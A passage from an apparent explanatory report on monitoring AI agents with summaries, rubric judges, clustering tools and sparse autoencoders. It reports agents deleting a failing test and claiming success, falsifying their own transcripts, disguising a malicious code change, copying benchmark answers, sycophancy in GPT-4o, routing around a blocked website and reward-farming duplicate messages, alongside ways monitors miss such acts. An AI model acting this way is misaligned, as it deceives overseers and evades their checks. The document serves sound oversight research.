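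Chu reports that during training, OpenAI flagged 2.15% of one model's summaries and 0.27% of another's because they contained instructions to hide failures or invent missing data. Chu also cites a study in which agents took prohibited actions after a summary left out a safety rule.

An agent's closing report is also a summary of its log. *MCAIR* (2026) uses the term "Agent Completion Unfaithfulness" for when an agent fails at a task but reports success, whether or not it meant to deceive. The agent that deleted a failing postage test did this when it told the developer it had fixed the program. A second model that relies on such a report to summarise the run will repeat the false claim, even though it has the whole log.

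### The case for summaries

Summaries tend to lose single events but keep repeated behaviour, which helps when the harm comes from repetition. In Anthropic's click fraud example, a model that reads 300 short summaries of one user's activity, all about clicking on advertisements, can detect the pattern even if many of the summaries leave out details.

Sumers and colleagues used these summaries alongside ordinary classifiers for harms the company already expected. The prompt for the summaries described levels of harm and gave examples, but also told the model to flag anything clearly harmful that the list did not cover. The model flagged attempts to buy ingredients and components for explosives, which the prompt had not specifically mentioned. Excluding use by known testers, the worst use the system found was a small amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces.

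Anthropic staff compared summaries of single interactions with the originals and rated each summary's accuracy and completeness as "Yes", "Mostly", "Partially" or "No". They rated 96% of the summaries "Mostly" or better for accuracy and 98% for completeness, but the post does not give the number of summaries rated. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, wrote the summaries, so current models may well do better.

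These good results are consistent with the poor results for judges of medical notes, because a model can write fairly complete summaries even if another model cannot pick out the incomplete ones. But at the same rates, a user with 300 interactions would have about 12 summaries with serious inaccuracies and six with serious gaps. Six gaps would hardly matter when looking for a habit that recurs in hundreds of interactions, but one gap can hide a serious act that happened only once.

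The second stage, which summarises all of a user's activity, was harder to test. Staff read the summary first. If it suggested a violation, they read the interactions it cited and a random sample of the user's other interactions. Sumers and colleagues found the summaries highly reliable, but this procedure mainly tests whether reported violations are real. If a summary left out a user's only harmful act, staff would have had no reason to read the original interactions and would not have recorded the omission as an error.

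### How METR and Redwood Research read the Hugging Face logs

The investigation of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows how much people may have to rely on summaries. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They had more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them several million tokens long. Even if the transcripts averaged only a million tokens, one person would need about 34 working years to read them.

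For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the investigators had agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, do most of the reading. They used about $400,000 in free computing credit from OpenAI. For each of twelve kinds of behaviour, the model went through every transcript, listed relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Other agents then studied the highest-rated entries and a random sample of the rest, went back to some of the transcripts, and wrote reports.

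The investigators could not keep up even with the reports, which came to well over a thousand pages. For three of the twelve searches, they had little time to read or use the final analysis. They also found that the reports were often hard to understand and often did not highlight the most important findings.

METR describes errors of all three kinds:

- **Unsupported statements.** One agent reported differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist.
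- **Omissions.** Another left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. A first search for deception also missed cases in which agents had falsified their own transcripts so that a different command appeared in place of the one they ran. A later search for tampering, with follow-up work, found at least 96 such cases.
- **Misleading emphasis.** An agent in the attack had proposed a malicious change to private Hugging Face code and described it as something harmless. The analysis agent's account did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive.

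The investigators noticed that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models that had taken part in the attack. The investigators saw no specific sign that it lied to them, but they could not rule it out.

#### How the investigators checked the results

The most useful check compared the agents' message board with the transcripts of their work. The investigators took 100 random messages from the board and had an analysis agent look for the transcript in which each was written. At first they had about 285 transcripts, and the agent could trace only three of the 15 sampled messages about Hugging Face. OpenAI later traced six. The check showed that most of the relevant activity was missing from the transcripts, and OpenAI eventually supplied a much larger set. With that set, the agent traced 93 of 100 messages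 to the exact action and probably found the author of six more.

Even an accurate summary of the first 285 transcripts could not have revealed this gap. The investigators found it because they also had the message board, a separate record of the same events.

They also checked the times that the agents had worked out for individual actions. They hid about 139,000 known times one by one and estimated each from the times around it. Half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds, and 99.8% were within five minutes, but the worst was about nine hours off. OpenAI then supplied 20 correct times for comparison, and these also matched closely.

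Both checks had correct answers to compare against. The accounts of what agents did and why were harder to verify, because a short passage made little sense without the surrounding text, and the investigators could not always read enough of it. METR expects that other errors remain. It thinks a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the known errors, but that nobody could have done a similar investigation by hand in the time available.

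### Ways to catch the errors

Citing the log makes unsupported statements much easier to find in both summaries and judges' verdicts. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to trace agents' claims to evidence, recommends making tracing a standard part of agent systems, though it describes existing work as fragmented. The citations have to lead to the original log rather than to another summary. In the Diplomacy study, the batch summaries quoted the summaries of single games, so an exact quotation could still repeat a mistake from the earlier summary.

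Citations do little about omissions, because a missing event has no citation. They also don't prevent misleading emphasis. The third summary of the billing case could cite step 5 correctly and still leave out the manager's instruction in step 1.

A developer can recover events that one summary omits by generating several independent summaries and keeping everything that any of them mentions. If each summary has a 30% chance of including a rare event, the chance that at least one of three includes it is 66%. Keeping only what most of the summaries include would be worse than using one summary, just as a majority vote among judges that are usually wrong is worse than using one judge. But keeping everything also keeps every invented event, so someone has to check each unusual claim against the log.

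The summaries also have to make different mistakes. METR had a second analysis agent review the misleadingly mild account of the malicious code change, and its review suggested that the account might have *overstated* the problem, because other agents had approved the change. Two readings by the same model can share the same bias. Using a different model, or prompting for the strangest event instead of the common patterns, would probably add more than a second reading by the same model.

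A model can also look for omissions by listing the facts in the source and checking whether each one is in the summary, which is more specific than asking whether anything is missing. Fox and colleagues found that this method helped, while rewording the prompt or taking a vote among judges did not produce usable detection. One version found 25% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the correct notes. Another did the same work in a single prompt, found 37% and wrongly flagged 6.2%. Both missed most of the notes with omissions, and both failed when a fact missing from one part of a note was mentioned elsewhere in it.

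The list of facts taken from an agent's log is itself a kind of summary. A 50,000-token log contains far more facts than a medical consultation, so a model has to choose which ones to list. If it leaves out the password in step 4, the later checks cannot detect the omission.

Checking a summary's statements against the log finds inventions but not omissions. To find omissions, people have to pick random parts of the log and check whether the summary leaves out anything important from them. Random samples can easily miss rare events, so a developer could plant some and count how many reach the final summary. If 40 incidents are planted, 30 appear in the first summaries and six in the final one, then the first stage keeps 75%, the second keeps 20% of those, and 15% survive overall. With only 40 incidents, the 95% range for the overall figure is about 7% to 29%, and it applies only to real incidents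 that resemble the planted ones.

If someone can define an event exactly, a program that searches the log is better than any summary. In the billing case, a search for every use of the billing data would find step 5 however anyone had described the run. METR's larger set of transcripts came from a simple text search for signs that an agent had used the message board. Text patterns were less successful at sorting what the agents had written, and left about 82,000 of the board's 1.2 million entries uncategorized.

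A search is also reliable only if the log is accurate. METR estimated that over 7% of its transcripts contained falsified commands, and a search of those transcripts finds the command shown instead of the one that ran. Inc. Russia reports that the technology blogger Simon Willison prefers detailed network logs and ordinary analysis tools to AI monitors. Layer 3 of OpenAI's system already compares transcripts with such logs, but the comparison is useful only if the agent cannot alter both records.

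## Why a rubric finds only what its author thought of

A program can search a log for an exact event only after someone has defined that event, and a judge with a rubric depends on the rubric's author in much the same way. This leads to the objection that judges and summaries look only for features that someone named in advance. A feature must also be described clearly enough for the judge to decide whether a given record has it, for example as "deletes a failing test" rather than "behaves badly". Even a well-described feature can be missing from a rubric, because the people who know about a fault may not be the people who write the questions.

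### Three kinds of search

A closed rubric is a fixed list of questions, and the judge returns only the answers. An open instruction, such as "report anything unusual", leaves the model to decide what deserves a mention. An unsupervised method proposes patterns before anyone names them, usually by grouping similar records or comparing one collection with another, and people then work out what the patterns mean. (Sparse autoencoders also learn their features without supervision, though the list is fixed once training ends.)

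A real case of cheating shows what each can return. SWE-bench is a benchmark on which agents repair known faults in software projects. The first tests of one model, iQuest-Coder-V1, used outdated copies of the projects that included a record of later changes, among them the official repairs. The agent could list those changes with a standard command, git log, and copy the answer. Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026), in *Hodoscope*, tried the second and third kinds of search on this case. The rubric in the first row is invented:

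| Search | Instruction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Closed rubric | Did the agent change any test? Did it alter files outside the project? | "No" to both |
| Open instruction | Look for suspicious or problematic behaviour | Claude Opus 4.6 called the command "a routine investigation step" |
| Unsupervised method | Show which actions this model takes more often than four others | A cluster of git log commands, 2% of the model's actions |

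When the researchers described the exploit and asked again, Claude Opus 4.6 recognised the cheating immediately. The test covered only one action and one judge, and the judge saw the command without the agent's later steps, which might have revealed the cheating. The test shows that an open instruction can fail, but it can't be used to estimate how often.

The unsupervised result showed only that the model used git log unusually often. A person had to look at some of those actions to see that the model was copying fixes.

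### What a perfect judge leaves out

Even a judge that never makes a mistake returns only answers to the rubric's questions, so two runs with the same answers look identical to anyone who reads only the verdicts. Ten yes-or-no questions have 1,024 possible sets of answers, and every run, however strange, gets one of them. In the SWE-bench example, an honest repair and a copied one each get "No" on both questions.

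To find the share of bad runs a system catches, multiply the share its rubric covers by the judge's recall on those runs. A perfect judge catches 70% of bad runs if its rubric covers 70% of them, while a judge with 80% recall catches 76% if its rubric covers 95%.

Testing the judge may not reveal what the rubric misses. If people label the test runs using the same rubric, they will mark the copied repair as harmless, and the judge will appear to have perfect recall. Corrections based on a small set of human labels have the same weakness unless the labellers can mark anything they think is wrong.

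Adding questions lets a rubric cover more faults, but it also adds false alarms and can add compute. If each question needs its own pass, fifty questions take fifty times as much compute as one. False alarms add up as they do with parallel judges. If each question wrongly flags 1% of harmless runs and the errors are independent, fifty questions together flag about 39%. The real figure would probably be lower, because one odd-looking run may trigger several questions. Later questions also tend to cover rarer faults. If a new question covers a fault that occurs in ten of a million runs, and it wrongly flags 0.1% of the others, it adds about 1,000 false flags and finds at most ten real cases.

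More detail in the prompt can make a good judge worse. Zhong and colleagues tested judges on ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks that agents can pass only by cheating. The standard prompt already told the judge to look for cheating and never to accept changes to the tests. The researchers then added six real examples and a warning that there were other ways to cheat. With the false-alarm rate held at 5%, GPT-4.1's recall rose from 36% to 44%, but recall fell from 86% to 58% for GPT-5.4-mini, a stronger judge set to reason at length. The researchers suggest that the examples may have focused the stronger model on particular patterns. They tried only one set of examples on one benchmark, so the size of the drop may differ on other tasks.

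An easier remedy is to add a catch-all category, like "other" in CAISI's rubric for cheating. This category covers behaviour the rubric doesn't list, but it works only if the judge identifies that behaviour as a problem.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. It flattered people, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. The company's own account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes the checks that came before the release:

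- Offline evaluations used fixed sets of prompts to test mathematics, coding, conversation, personality and general usefulness.
- Safety evaluations mostly covered harm by malicious users, along with answers on high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health.
- Experts spent time talking to the model, in what staff called "vibe checks".
- In A/B tests, a small number of users tried the new version, and OpenAI looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between answers and their patterns of use.

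The offline evaluations generally looked good, and the users in the A/B tests seemed to like the model. None of the evaluations used to decide on deployment tracked sycophancy.

OpenAI staff had nevertheless discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and the Model Spec, the company's description of how its models should behave, discouraged it. Researchers there were also studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but their work had not become part of the release process. The case therefore supports a narrower claim than the one in the objection. OpenAI needed to test for a fault it already knew about, and grading the existing tests more accurately would not have helped.

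The A/B tests were especially poor at detecting sycophancy, because they measured users' approval, which a sycophantic model is good at winning. OpenAI had also added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings when training the update, so the model was trained partly on the same kind of feedback later used to test it. OpenAI's early assessment was that this reward and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

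The expert testers came closest to an open search. They did not explicitly report sycophancy, but some were concerned about the model's tone and style, and some said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed these impressions against the good test results and released the update, a decision it later called wrong. The mistake is easier to see in hindsight. In its account, OpenAI does not report how many earlier updates had also felt slightly off to someone. If testers often have such doubts, delaying every release because of them will delay many good ones.

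OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations, which would catch the same fault next time. It also promised changes that could help with faults nobody has listed. It would let behaviour problems block a release even when the only evidence was qualitative, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early.

### Agents need a written boundary

The same action by an agent can be acceptable or a serious breach, depending on what the agent had permission to do. "A monitoring system can only be as good as the boundary it checks against," Chetan Arora of Monash University told The Indian Express. He gave the example of an OpenAI agent that was gathering public data on medical spending. When Australia's Medicare website blocked one route, the agent tried another. Arora thinks a monitor should treat that sequence as a warning sign. A judge without a rule about refusals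 could reasonably take the second attempt for ordinary persistence.

A developer could instead list everything the agent may do and have the judge flag anything else. This would catch many actions that nobody foresaw, without needing a description of each one. It would not have caught the copied repairs, since almost any coding agent is allowed to run git log. Arora lists misuse of an authorised tool among the behaviours that current monitors are likely to miss. He also mentions slow, persistent attempts, coordination between agents, and agents that edit their own logs.

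The Indian Express also reports METR's analysis of a simple monitor that reviews each action before an agent carries it out. An action may fall outside the monitor's criteria, never reach the monitor, or get past it undetected, and a human reviewer may wrongly clear one the monitor stopped. A more accurate judge would help only with actions that reach it and fall within its criteria.

### Summaries can report what nobody asked about

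The objection fits rubric judges well but summaries less well. Anthropic's summariser, for example, flagged attempts to buy explosive ingredients. Sumers and colleagues adopted hierarchical summaries partly because classifiers trained on particular harms could not easily reveal unexpected ones.

The Diplomacy summaries also produced hypotheses that nobody had listed in advance. Yan and colleagues report one that the model increasingly focused on opposing Germany, and others about invalid orders and confusion about the state of the game. The summaries largely missed smaller habits that sparse autoencoder features picked up, such as speaking as Napoleon and issuing ultimatums. Yan and colleagues think this is partly because the summaries covered whole games, while the features came only from the model's own messages and actions.

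#### Clio and its successors

Anthropic built Clio to find patterns in conversations without deciding beforehand what they would be. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe the process:

1. A model answers a question about each conversation, such as what task the user wanted done.
2. The system turns each answer into an embedding and groups answers with similar numbers.
3. A model reads examples from each group and writes a title and a description.
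4. The system arranges the groups into broader categories, which staff can explore on a map.

In one group of conversations, many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same subject. No conversation broke Anthropic's rules on its own. Anthropic investigated the accounts, found that they were coordinated, and removed them.

Staff also used Clio to look for gaps in Anthropic's safety classifiers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated how concerning each conversation was, and they compared the average rating in each group with how often the classifiers flagged conversations in that group. The classifiers wrongly flagged requests for help with résumés and combat statistics from Dungeons & Dragons, and often missed translations of sexually explicit text. Because staff treated Claude's ratings as correct, this comparison could not reveal an error that Claude and the classifiers shared.

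Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics. Clio put 94% of them in the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. The 5% figure suggests about 20 categories with perhaps a thousand conversations each, so the test mainly shows that Clio can recover common topics. The researchers warn that Clio is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse and cannot prove that a behaviour is absent. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so cost is not a strong objection to this kind of search.

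Anthropic renamed the system Anthropic Insights in August 2026, according to an update to the original announcement, *Clio* (2024). Anthropic has also let teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR use it to investigate their own questions in roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. A similar system, *CALLIOPE* (2026), works without embeddings. It checks its groups by giving a model several summaries from one group and one from another, then asking it to pick the odd one out. This tests whether the groups are distinct, but a behaviour that never formed a group would not affect the score.

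#### Docent

The research organisation Transluce introduced Docent in March 2025. Zhong and colleagues explain that it turns a user's plain-language question into a precise rubric, searches transcripts for matches and counts them. They class it as supervised because the user needs to have some behaviour in mind.

Such a tool can still help with discovery by making a vague suspicion quick to test, but someone has to think of the questions first. For example, a tester who thought the new GPT-4o felt slightly off could ask how often it praised a bad plan or agreed with a false statement, and compare the count with the old version's.

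#### Comparing two sets of outputs

A model can also propose the questions. Researchers have used language models to describe differences between collections of text since at least 2022, according to *Towards data-centric interpretability with sparse autoencoders*. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses one version of this method as a baseline. Two models answer the same prompts, and a third model reads each pair of answers and lists the differences. It then summarises or groups the differences to find the most common ones. A judge checks every answer for each proposed property, and the researchers compare how often the property occurs in each model's answers.

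The last step is an ordinary closed rubric, except that a model wrote the questions after seeing the data. The judge's count can show that a proposed difference isn't real, but it can't find one that the first model never proposed. In the earlier study, comparing three models with others this way took 25.3 million tokens, which would cost about $63 even if every token were billed at Gemini 2.5 Flash's output price.

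The GPT-4o update would have suited this method, because OpenAI had an old and a new version that could answer the same prompts. If the prompts had included doubtful plans or requests for personal advice, a model would probably have detected that the new version was more flattering. Prompts about mathematics and coding would have revealed much less of this difference.

Hodoscope, the tool that found the git log cluster, compares what agents do without asking a model which differences matter. A model first describes each action in two short lines, one for what the agent did and one for why. The software places the descriptions on a map, with similar ones close together, and calculates how densely each group of runs fills each area. It then subtracts the average density of the other groups:

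difference = density of this group − average density of the other groups

Reviewers start where the difference is greatest. Zhong and colleagues did this on Commit0, a benchmark in which agents rewrite code removed from a project, and found that agents could recover the original code from the project's history, a fault nobody had reported. After the benchmark's maintainers fixed it, one model's score fell from 50% to 18.8%, and four others lost about 12 percentage points each.

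In three tests, a reviewer who followed Hodoscope's ranking would have reached a confirmed case of cheating within about four actions on average. A reviewer reading in random order would have needed about 6, 29 and 91 actions respectively. But between 1% and 17% of the actions in the groups under examination were cheating, so the tests are weak evidence of how well the ranking would find faults as rare as a break-in. One of the comparisons, covering 11,855 actions, cost about $35.

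### What still limits open searches

The prompt determines what an open search can find, even when the prompt lists no faults. If Clio groups conversations by the user's task, a flattering answer and a frank answer to the same request end up in the same group. An analyst could instead group conversations by how the assistant responded to the user's opinions, but would first have to suspect that this mattered.

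Hodoscope's prompt tells the model to leave out the names of files and software projects, so that similar actions from different projects appear close together. This made the search more efficient in all three tests, but sometimes the name is the important part. If an agent is allowed to read customer records but not billing records, Hodoscope could describe both actions as reading a file. A reviewer can still open the original action, but the map would give them no reason to.

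The choice and order of the records also affect what a model finds. Jiang and colleagues planted ten texts with unusual combinations of features, such as Croatian with many emojis, among 990 others. They then asked a language model to find even small correlations in the whole collection. When they shuffled the texts and repeated the test, the model found the planted patterns only some of the time, even with its randomness setting at zero. A single reading could therefore miss a pattern that the same model would find with the texts in another order.

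Comparisons also depend on the groups being different. If every model cheats equally often, cheating does not stand out. A fault that occurs in a single run may also be too rare to form a visible cluster. A developer may need to compare the same agents in several ways, such as by version, task and date.

A model also has to identify what is worth reporting. Claude Opus 4.6 treated `git log` as routine, which it usually is. Jiang and colleagues found that language models asked to compare outputs tended to propose broad qualities such as "flawed reasoning", while sparse autoencoders identified more specific habits such as asking clarifying questions.

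A plausible hypothesis may also have little practical use. In the Diplomacy study, the three experts judged 90% of the summariser's hypotheses helpful on average. Yan and colleagues then tested whether each hypothesis helped language models tell which of two excerpts came from later in training. Only three of the 14 did. The excerpts were 250 tokens long, which put hypotheses about long-term strategy at a disadvantage. But the experts had approved of nearly all the hypotheses, so their ratings would have helped little in picking out those three.

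## Labelling text with sparse autoencoder features instead

Yan and colleagues also searched the Diplomacy games with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which turns the numbers inside a language model into a long list of labels for a text. A program can then count how often each label applies, without anyone writing questions beforehand or a model first describing the text in words. The method still uses language models later to name the labels and check the findings, so it has some of the same weaknesses as LLM judges.

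### From text to labels

The method has five steps:

1. A reader model processes the text, and the software records its activations for each token.
2. The SAE encodes each token's activations as features.
3. The software pools the features of all the tokens in a document.
4. A language model names each feature from examples of text that activate it.
5. A program compares how often each feature occurs in different collections of documents, or how it changes over training.

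The second step is needed because activations mean little on their own. A model usually spreads one concept over many activations and uses each activation for many concepts. The SAE rewrites them as a much longer list of features, nearly all of which are zero for any one token. If *x* is the list of activations, the features *a* are

*a* = σ(*W*₁*x* + *b*₁)

Here *W*₁ is a table of weights, *b*₁ is a list of constants, and σ replaces negative values with zero. Suppose a token has two activations, 3 and 1. A feature with weights 1 and 0 and constant −1 gets the value 2. A feature with weights −1 and 1 and constant 0 gets −2, which σ replaces with zero, so only the first feature is active.

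The SAE then tries to rebuild the activations from the features:

*x̂* = *W*₂*a* + *b*₂

In the simplest version, training adjusts the weights and constants to minimise

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ × (sum of the features)

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activations. The second penalises heavy use of features, and λ sets the balance between the two. The SAE has to describe each token with few features, so each feature tends to take on one recurring meaning, such as mentions of dogs.

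The reader model can differ from the model that wrote the text. Jiang and colleagues used Llama 3.3 70B to read all their text, with an SAE that has 65,536 features, about 121 of which are active for an average token. Goodfire trained this SAE on chatbot conversations and introduced it in *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B*. Yan and colleagues used Gemma 3 27B with an SAE from Google DeepMind that has about 262,000 features.

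Jiang and colleagues give each document one value per feature, which is the feature's highest value on any token. If a feature scores 0, 4.1 and 0.7 on a document's three tokens, its value for the document is 4.1. To name a feature, they show a language model ten passages that activate it, with the active tokens marked, and ten that don't, and ask what separates the two sets.

Jiang and colleagues then compare the models by subtraction. If a feature named "asks the user for more detail" is active in 46% of one model's answers, 20% of a second model's and 15% of a third's, they subtract the higher of the other two figures from the first to get a difference of 26 percentage points. The program does this for every feature and lists the largest differences first.

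### Differences between models

Jiang and colleagues first tested the method on differences they already knew. They compared film descriptions from one genre with descriptions from others, and ordinary chatbot answers with versions in a different tone. GPT-5 scored the top five features against the known difference, giving 1 for the same meaning, 0.5 for a related one and 0 for an unrelated one. The SAE averaged 0.75 for genres and 0.80 for tones. When they gave GPT-5 both sets of texts and asked for the main difference, its answers scored 0.90 and 0.78. For these fairly easy comparisons, the SAE offered no clear advantage over asking a strong model.

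The next test compared ten recent models' answers to the same 1,000 prompts. A language model renamed the 200 features with the largest differences and merged them into at most ten hypotheses. A judge then checked every answer against each hypothesis. Grok-4 offered further help 46 percentage points more often than GPT-5, the next highest. Grok-4 also asked for clarification unusually often. One riddle describes eggs going in and out of a carton, then asks how many have left the basket. Grok-4 pointed out that no basket had been mentioned before and answered several versions of the question.

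On average, the SAE's hypotheses described larger differences than those from two methods that used only language models. But one of those methods also found Grok-4's habit of offering more help, with the same 46-point gap. When the researchers compared two sets of answers at a time, the SAE's hypotheses together covered about as many distinctive answers as those from the other methods, or slightly fewer. The SAE's main advantage was in comparing many models at once.

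Features can also capture how a text is written, separately from its subject. Jiang and colleagues searched for chatbot answers in which the model was stuck in a loop. Ordinary embeddings favoured answers that discussed repetition, while the SAE found answers that kept repeating the same phrase. On a measure of ranking quality that runs from 0 to 1, the SAE scored 0.53, and an embedding search that used an LLM to write example phrases scored 0.13. A developer looking for agents that behave evasively would want the same distinction, because many harmless conversations are about evasion.

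### Unexpected combinations

An SAE can also find pairs of features that occur together surprisingly often. Jiang and colleagues measure this with normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI). If *P*(*i*) and *P*(*j*) are the shares of documents with each feature and *P*(*i*, *j*) is the share with both, then

NPMI = ln[*P*(*i*, *j*) / (*P*(*i*) × *P*(*j*))] ÷ −ln *P*(*i*, *j*)

The result is 0 if the features occur independently and 1 if they only ever occur together. Suppose that in 1,000 texts, a "Croatian" feature is active in 12, an "emoji" feature in 15, and both in 10. If the features were independent, we would expect both to be active in about 0.2 texts, so the NPMI is high, at 0.87. The researchers keep pairs with a high NPMI whose names have little in common, which removes obvious pairs such as "dogs" and "pets".

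This recovered the planted combinations, such as Croatian with emojis, that a language model had found on only some shufflings of the texts. The researchers repeated the test with 10,000 texts. The language model read these in ten batches of 1,000 and could propose up to ten correlations per batch. The table shows in how many batches it found each combination, depending on how many of the texts were planted:

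| Planted combination | 0.2% planted | 0.5% planted | 1% planted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Croatian and emojis | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Baseball rules and slang | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Economics and academic tone | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Economics and conservative views | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

The comparison favours the SAE in two ways. The language model could make only ten proposals per batch, while the SAE could return a long list of pairs. The researchers also knew what they had planted, and searched the SAE's list for words such as "Croatian" and "emoji". A person without that knowledge would have to inspect the list pair by pair. Nearly two billion pairs are possible. *Towards data-centric interpretability with sparse autoencoders* acknowledges that many of the top candidates come from poorly named features or from a single token that activates both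 features.

Jiang and colleagues got a more convincing result from data in which nobody had planted anything, using 10,000 of the examples used to train Tulu 3, an openly available model. Features for mathematics and lists in the prompts correlated with features for hope in the answers. The researchers read the examples and found that many answers to mathematical problems included "I hope it is correct".

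They then wrote new prompts to test Tulu 3 and found that it had learned the habit, especially for problems with several parts and a character in the story. It sometimes used the phrase for programming problems of the same form too. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a model from the same family without this training, never used it. A language model that looked for correlations in the same data had missed the pattern. The phrase is harmless, but someone writing a rubric would have had little reason to check for it.

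### What the cost figure counts

Jiang and colleagues report that their method costs two to eight times less than the methods that use only language models. The figure is a count of tokens for generating hypotheses:

| Comparison | SAE | Two LLM methods |
|---|---|---|
| Ten recent models | 3.5 million | 25.3 and 27.5 million |
| A fine-tuned model and its original | 0.7 million | 1.7 and 1.3 million |
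| Answers with and without a notice about testing or deployment | 7.4 million | 15.4 and 13.3 million |

The SAE method's largest saving comes from processing each model's answers once and reusing the features in every comparison, while the other methods start again each time. With only two sets of answers, the saving is about twofold.

The count leaves out the judge that checks the hypotheses, which both approaches need. The ten models' 10,000 answers came to 2.4 million tokens for the reader model. Ten of the SAE's hypotheses passed the check, and checking only those ten against every answer would take 24 million tokens, not counting the judge's instructions. If the other methods needed the same amount of checking, the ten-model comparison would take about 27 million tokens with the SAE and 49 million with the other methods, so the SAE would reduce token use by less than half.

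The count also treats a token read by Llama as equal to a token processed by Gemini 2.5 Flash, although their prices differ. This may overstate the relative expense of using the SAE, because Llama only reads the answers and doesn't write anything. But the count also leaves out training the SAE and naming its features, which only has to be done once and can be shared by many projects.

Reading the Diplomacy games this way was not especially cheap. The standard sample of 900 games contains about 45 million tokens. Yan and colleagues divided each game into windows of 1,024 tokens, starting a new one every 512 tokens, so the reader model processed nearly every token twice. It needed only the first half of its layers to produce the activations, so the total computation roughly equalled one full reading by a model with 27 billion parameters. At its list price, Gemini 2.5 Flash could read the same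 games once for about $14.

Once the reader model had read the games, Yan and colleagues could compare features with the stage of training, with the reward, or between the two training runs without running the model again. A judge would have to reread the games for each new question.

### What the features showed in the Diplomacy games

Yan and colleagues looked for features that became more or less common over the 25 batches of the successful run. They summarised each feature's values over a game in four ways, such as the highest value or the sum, and used two measures of how consistently each summary rose or fell from batch to batch. This gave eight scores per feature, and a feature with a high score on any of them became a candidate.

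Many candidate features were of little use, even when their names were accurate. For example, a developer learns little from a feature that responds to possessive pronouns until other features show that the model uses "my" and "your" to divide up the map. A language model therefore rated how interesting each feature was from 1 to 5, and the researchers discarded those below 3. The language model then grouped similar features into "meta-features", each with a joint description.

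The most striking meta-feature combined four features related to Napoleon, empire and royal titles. The model played France and increasingly wrote as an emperor as training went on. The features for empire and royal titles rose sharply at batch 13. Yan and colleagues also counted related keywords, and the counts followed a similar curve.

Another feature detected duplicate messages. Messages earned a small reward, so the model could earn more by repeating them. The feature led the researchers to examine this part of the games by hand, where they unexpectedly noticed that the model had also begun to write duplicate diary entries, which earned nothing. Features for the two habits rose together, and a search for repeated text confirmed both. The model seems to have extended a rewarded habit to a similar action that had no reward.

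The features also distinguished the successful run from the failed one before the reward did. The two runs earned similar rewards until batch 9, but a simple classifier using 20 features could tell their games apart fairly well from batch 6. Nearly all of the signal came from one feature, which responded when the model correctly used the tool that ends a phase of the game. Only the model in the successful run had learned to use this tool.

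A warning three batches early could save money on a long training run, but the researchers had only two runs and knew which one had failed. At batch 6, the classifier could show only that the runs differed. A program that counted successful calls to the tool would probably have given the same warning, if someone had thought to count them.

### Testing the hypotheses

Yan and colleagues put the SAE's hypotheses through the same two tests as those from the summaries, first with the three experts, who were developers of the Diplomacy environment, and then with language models. Unlike the summaries, the meta-features did well in both:

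| Source of hypotheses | Worth exploring | Easy to apply | Helped language models significantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 90% | 86% | 3 of 14 |
| Meta-features | 85% | 83% | 26 of 29 |
| Single features | 63% | 72% | 9 of 20 |

#### The test with language models

Each language model read two 250-token excerpts, one from the first five batches and one from the last five, and picked the later one. It answered once without a hypothesis and once with one, for example that imperial role-play increases with training. A hypothesis counted as significant if it raised three models' combined accuracy by more than chance would explain. The Napoleon meta-feature raised accuracy by 47 percentage points, and a meta-feature about the model correcting itself mid-thought raised it by 53.

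The choice of excerpts makes these gains look better than they are. One excerpt was random, but the other came from a passage in which the feature was active. If the hypothesis described an increase, that passage came from late training. A language model told that imperial talk increases could correctly choose the excerpt containing it, even if imperial talk had been equally common throughout training. The test therefore mainly shows that a language model can recognise the behaviour from its description, while the evidence that the behaviour increased comes from the counts.

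Yan and colleagues also tried choosing both excerpts at random. The average gain for hypotheses from features was then 7 points, compared with 8 in the original version, and for summaries it stayed at 8. This suggests that the choice of excerpts had little effect on average. But they do not report the random version separately for meta-features, and the choice could have mattered far more for the five they list, which had gains of 34 to 53 points.

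The comparison with summaries is also uncertain. One hypothesis from the summaries raised accuracy by 27 points, but its reported *p*-value is 0.65, so chance would produce a gain this large about two times in three. With the 50 pairs of excerpts that the paper describes, a 27-point gain could not have a *p*-value above about 0.09. These hypotheses may have had far fewer usable pairs, in which case 3 of 14 probably understates how many were useful.

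The short excerpts also suit the SAE's hypotheses better, because 250 tokens can show a royal title but seldom a change of strategy.

Language models named the features and wrote the group descriptions, and language models also judged whether the descriptions helped. Without a hypothesis, the three judges agreed little more than they would by chance (0.04 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). With one, their agreement rose to 0.61. Yan and colleagues take this as evidence that the hypotheses contain a real signal, but the judges may also have agreed because all three followed the same hint.

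#### The test with people

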